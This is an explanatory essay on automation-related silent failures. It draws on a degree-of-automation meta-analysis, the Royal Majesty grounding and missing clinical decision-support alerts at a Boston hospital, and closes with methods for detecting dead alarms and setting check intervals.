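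A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of the work, for example by choosing an action as well as assessing the situation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise its conclusion with a lumberjack analogy: the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The figures below are average rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A positive value means the measure tended to rise with the degree of automation.

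| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |

The correlations measure how consistently the results went in one direction, not how much worse people performed. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two.

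The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared systems that only supplied information with systems that also chose an action. The correlation was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Judging by the individual results, the second figure seems to come from only two experiments, both by the Berlin researchers. If that finding holds up, an alarm that leaves the decision to the nurse should be less risky when it fails than a system that also adjusts the treatment.

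Most of these experiments used students, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that the results would apply to professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), they tested expert operators in a full nuclear power plant simulator, using a computerised procedure system with several degrees of automation. More automation did not make the operators worse at handling failures, and their awareness scores improved. Jamieson and Skraaning also argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so performance in complex ones is hard to predict from experimental data.

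Wickens and colleagues reply that the procedure system never failed. A valve in the plant did, and a working aid could well help people deal with that. For the awareness measure, operators had to say which readings were important, not what the readings currently were. With only eight crews in each condition, the study could not rule out a modest effect, and the operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt less involved when there was more automation.

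The point about the valve matters most for clinical alarms, because it means the simulator study can't show whether professionals cope well or badly when their alarm stops working. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex workplaces. The meta-analysis is also limited here, because its measure of performance after a breakdown began when people had to take over the task. When an alarm stays silent, the harder part may be realizing that there is a task to take over.

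### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

A shipping accident shows how equipment and people can both miss a silent failure. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) is the official account. The cruise ship left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995, with 1,509 people on board. An autopilot steered it along a programmed track using positions from a GPS receiver. Soon after departure, the navigator compared the GPS position with one from Loran-C, an older system that uses radio stations on land, and the two agreed to within about a mile.

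At 12:52, a loose cable at the GPS antenna interrupted the signal. The signal returned briefly and then disappeared for good at about 13:11. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which means estimating the position from the ship's speed and heading. This takes no account of wind and current, and an east-north-easterly wind was slowly pushing the ship off its track. Four safeguards could have warned the crew:

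- **The receiver's own warning** was a series of chirps lasting one second, followed by the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the main console. It had a connection for a loud external alarm, but the installer had not used it.
- **The autopilot** ignored the receiver's signal that its data were invalid. The autopilot's designers had expected a failed receiver to send blank or unchanging positions, so the console went on showing a normal map.
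- **The position alarm** compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own estimate and sounded if they were more than 200 metres apart. Both now came from the same speed and heading, so they agreed with each other while both were wrong.
- **The depth alarm** still had its harbour setting of 0 metres. At the usual 3 metres, it would have sounded several times before the grounding, possibly as much as 40 minutes ahead.

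The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they used the GPS position, so the chart always matched the console and could not reveal a GPS error. The chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS with the Loran-C at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found a difference of about a mile. That is hard to believe, because the Loran-C gave the correct position at the grounding and the ship was already far to the west by early evening. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

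At about 18:45, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. Glare on the water stopped him from confirming it by eye, but he accepted it as the entrance buoy because the GPS showed the ship on course.

The second officer took over at 20:00. Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on Nantucket Island and not normally visible from the lanes. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing more. He told the captain that he had seen the next buoy, although he had not. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Shortly after 22:10, a lookout reported blue and white water ahead, and he again did nothing. The ship ran aground at 22:25, about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody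 was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million.

Accounts differ on how long the fault went unnoticed. Lee and See give 24 hours. The NTSB gives more than 34 hours, but the times it records for the loss of signal and the grounding are a little over 33 hours apart. The longer figure is close to the total time since the ship left the pier.

The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, but also their training, the design of the equipment and the second officer's failure to act on the signs. The agency suggests that the officers had come to use the position alarm as their main check on the GPS, although it was meant to be a backup. Earlier GPS problems had usually set off the alarm and made the map jump, so the officers had learned to take silence as a sign that the GPS was working. The system had also been reliable for over three years.

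In terms of the three levels, the officers first failed to perceive the letters on the receiver, and the second officer later heard about the red lights but did not understand what they meant. The investigators could only infer what the officers believed, and automation alone does not explain why one of them lied about a buoy. The equipment faults are much better documented, and they show that a second alarm is of little use if it depends on the same information as the first.

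### Hospital alerts that stopped appearing

*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes four faults in the electronic records of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The researchers had access to the alert logs and source code, so they could compare the number of alerts that appeared with an estimate of how many should have.

Amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug, can damage the thyroid. One reminder prompted clinicians to order a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In November 2009, the system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the reminder. It still appeared for patients already taking the drug, whose records kept the old code, but not for patients who started the drug after the change.

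For the first year, the fault had no effect because new patients were not yet due for a test. After that, the number of reminders slowly fell as some patients stopped the drug and others started it. No one noticed the fault until February 2013, when one of the researchers was demonstrating the system and the reminder failed to appear for several test patients. Staff fixed it the next day. By then, the system had issued 23,519 reminders instead of the expected 33,293. The reminders that did appear were for the right patients, so their PPV would not have revealed the fault.

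The discovery led the researchers to plot daily counts for all 201 active alerts, and they found another silent failure. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped in 2009 and restarted in 2011. Someone had added conditions about the patient's sex and smoking status, apparently by mistake, without specifying which values should count, so the conditions were never met and the reminder never appeared. Similar reminders for children aged one, three and four kept working, which may have made the gap harder to notice.

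| Alert | Cause | Estimated effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test with amiodarone | Changed drug code | 9,774 missing | Over three years |
| Lead test at age two | Mistaken edit | 176,708 missing | 850 days |
| Reminders in general | Software upgrade | 859,182 extra | A few days |
| Antiplatelet drugs in heart disease | Fault in a separate drug-classification service | 69,592 extra | 19 days |

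Users almost immediately reported both faults that produced extra alerts. After the upgrade, for instance, a healthy two-month-old boy's record showed recommendations for mammograms and cervical smears. Nobody reported the missing alerts. Four cases from one hospital are too few to give a reliable ratio, but the difference between detection in days and in years is what one would expect if people notice wrong alerts and overlook missing ones.

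The figures are counts of alerts, not patients. The number of missed tests was probably much smaller, because the same reminder can appear several times for one patient and a clinician may order the test without being reminded. Wright and colleagues did not measure harm.

They also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for hospital computer systems. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one such malfunction, and 11 had four or more a year. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so the survey can't show how common malfunctions are in general, but it is more useful on how they are detected. Twenty-four of the 29 had learned of malfunctions from user reports, while only nine had found any by testing and six by reviewing reports of how the alerts were performing. Users mostly report unwanted alerts, so these hospitals probably had silent failures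 that they had not found.

Later work suggests that other hospitals share these causes. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) reports similar patterns across organisations and record systems, including updated codes, software upgrades and errors in moving alerts between computing environments. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions involving the way a patient takes a drug. Some produced false alerts and others suppressed true ones. A common cause was a list of routes that included some by which the drug does not reach the whole body. For example, a reminder to start a drug could fail to appear if the software treated a skin cream as the tablet the patient needed.

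### Does reliability information protect against failure?

Telling staff that an alarm misses some events could prompt them to check patients when it is silent, but telling them that it misses very few could discourage these checks. The experiments described earlier support both possibilities.

In the simulated chemical plant, Manzey and colleagues found that students checked many more green lights after a small fall in the NPV, but the increase was much smaller when they had an extra task. People can therefore respond to a known risk of misses, but may not respond much when they are busy.

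The drone experiment by Du and colleagues shows how a reassuring figure could lead people to miss threats when a detector fails. Students who knew the poorer detector's NPV left 84% of silences unchecked, compared with 38% among those given its hit and correct-rejection rates. If the detector had gone dead and the students had behaved the same way, with a threat in 30 of every 100 trials, the first group would have missed about 25 threats per 100 trials and the second about 11. These estimates are hypothetical because the detectors in the experiment never failed. Feedback after each trial would also have soon revealed the problem to the students, whereas a nurse would have to wait much longer for such feedback.

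A fixed accuracy figure therefore can't protect anyone from a sudden failure, and a high one may make the failure harder to notice. It would be better to state that the figure applies only while the system is working, and to show separately whether it is. Hiding the NPV instead would lead to needless checks on days when the system is working.

Information that changes from moment to moment is more promising. The pilots in the icing experiment reversed wrong decisions more often when they could see the aid's confidence change. On the *Royal Majesty*, the GPS receiver had detected its own loss of signal, so a clear message on the main console could have warned the officers within the first hours. But such information helps only if the equipment can detect the fault. The amiodarone reminder was following its rule exactly, so no measure of its confidence would have dropped.

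Users' own doubts may not help much either. In Leroy and colleagues' study of autism diagnosis, clinicians' confidence was high whether the software was right or wrong. The study was small and tested wrong suggestions, not missing ones. But if people feel confident when a wrong answer is on the screen, they are unlikely to feel doubtful when an alert fails to appear.

### How to find a silent failure

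After the *Royal Majesty* grounding, the NTSB recommended that critical alarms on ships sound continuously until someone silences them, and that navigation systems compare positions from several independent receivers. It also called for designers to work out how each component could fail and what the crew would then see. That analysis would probably have exposed the problems on the *Royal Majesty*.

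A bedside monitor can likewise warn that a sensor has come off or that it has lost its network connection. These warnings have their own PPV, however. If sensors come off twenty times a day, staff may learn to ignore the warning that matters. A power light is weak evidence that a device's alarms are working, because it would stay on even if the alarm rule or the connection to the nurses' station failed.

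**Counting alerts.** A hospital can compare the number of alerts each day with the number it would normally expect. Wright and colleagues estimated the expected number from the long-term trend and from whether it was a weekday or a weekend. If alerts arrive independently at an average rate of *r* a day, the chance of seeing none for *t* days while the system is working is

*e*^(−*rt*).

The probability of a silence occurring by chance falls below 1% once *rt*, the expected number of alarms in that period, reaches about 4.6. The missing lead reminders should have appeared about 208 times a day, so one silent day was enough to show that something was wrong. An alarm that normally sounds once a week would have to be silent for about 32 days to reach the same threshold, and one that sounds once a year for more than four and a half years.

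Slow declines are also difficult to catch, even when alerts are common. The number of amiodarone reminders fell so gradually that week-to-week comparisons would have shown little. It would have been better to compare the number of reminders with the number of patients on the drug who were overdue for a test, provided that the hospital did not use the old drug code to find those patients.

Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, looked for faulty alerts across a large health system, mainly because staff override so many alerts. Override rates can help identify alerts that appear when they shouldn't, but not alerts that never appear, so a hospital also needs a list of the alerts it expects to see.

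The only quick way to check a rare alarm is to create the conditions that should set it off. Staff could use a simulated patient for a bedside monitor and a fictional patient record for a computer alert. The test should confirm that the alarm reaches the person who is supposed to respond, since a monitor can detect a problem and still fail to notify anyone. Wright and colleagues recommend testing alerts in the live system, including those nobody meant to change, after every related change and every major upgrade. They also recommend that someone other than an alert's builder test it. These steps might well have caught the mistaken edit to the lead reminder.

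A nurse can check patients at set times, whether or not an alarm has sounded. Each check has to use information that doesn't come from the monitor, such as a count of the patient's breaths. Copying the monitor's oxygen reading into the chart would repeat the officers' mistake of plotting GPS positions to check the GPS.

How often to check depends on how often the system fails and how much harm an unnoticed failure does. Let *C* be the cost of one check, *λ* the average number of failures a day and *H* the harm from each day that a failure goes unnoticed. If staff check every *T* days and a check always reveals a failure, each failure lasts *T*/2 days on average before they find it. When failures are rare, the total cost per day is roughly

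*C*/*T* + *λHT*/2,

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*C* ÷ *λH*).

Suppose a monitor fails once in 500 days and each day of unnoticed failure does 1,000 times as much harm as a check. The best interval between checks is then one day. If failures were four times as rare, the best interval would only double, to two days. Greater reliability therefore justifies fewer checks, but not in direct proportion. The formula covers only equipment failures. A patient at high risk may need more frequent checks because even a working alarm misses some events.

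### Lost awareness and lost skill

People who have handed a task to a machine may not notice when it stops, or they may notice but no longer be able to do the task well themselves. The same automation can cause both problems, but they need different remedies.

The captain of the *Royal Majesty* had mainly lost awareness of where the ship was. When it suddenly veered at about 22:20, he ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar and saw that Nantucket was less than 10 miles away. He still knew how to find the ship's position, and did so within five minutes once he had a reason to. A loud alarm from the GPS receiver would probably have helped him during the previous 33 hours, but more practice with radar would not have.

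The second officer's training was inadequate in another way. He had learned the system by reading manuals, watching colleagues and using it under supervision for three weeks, which the NTSB notes probably gave him very little experience of malfunctions. None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis trained people by letting the automation fail during practice, although other research has found that such training affects how people perform with automation. The results might therefore overstate the problems of people who have practised with failures, but they might be quite accurate for hospital staff who haven't.

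A hospital could use simulation to test for the two problems separately. In one exercise, the instructor would tell nurses that the central monitors had failed and see how well they assessed patients without them. Poor results would suggest that the nurses had lost the skill or had never practiced it enough. In the other, the instructor would disconnect the alarms without telling anyone and measure how long the nurses took to notice.
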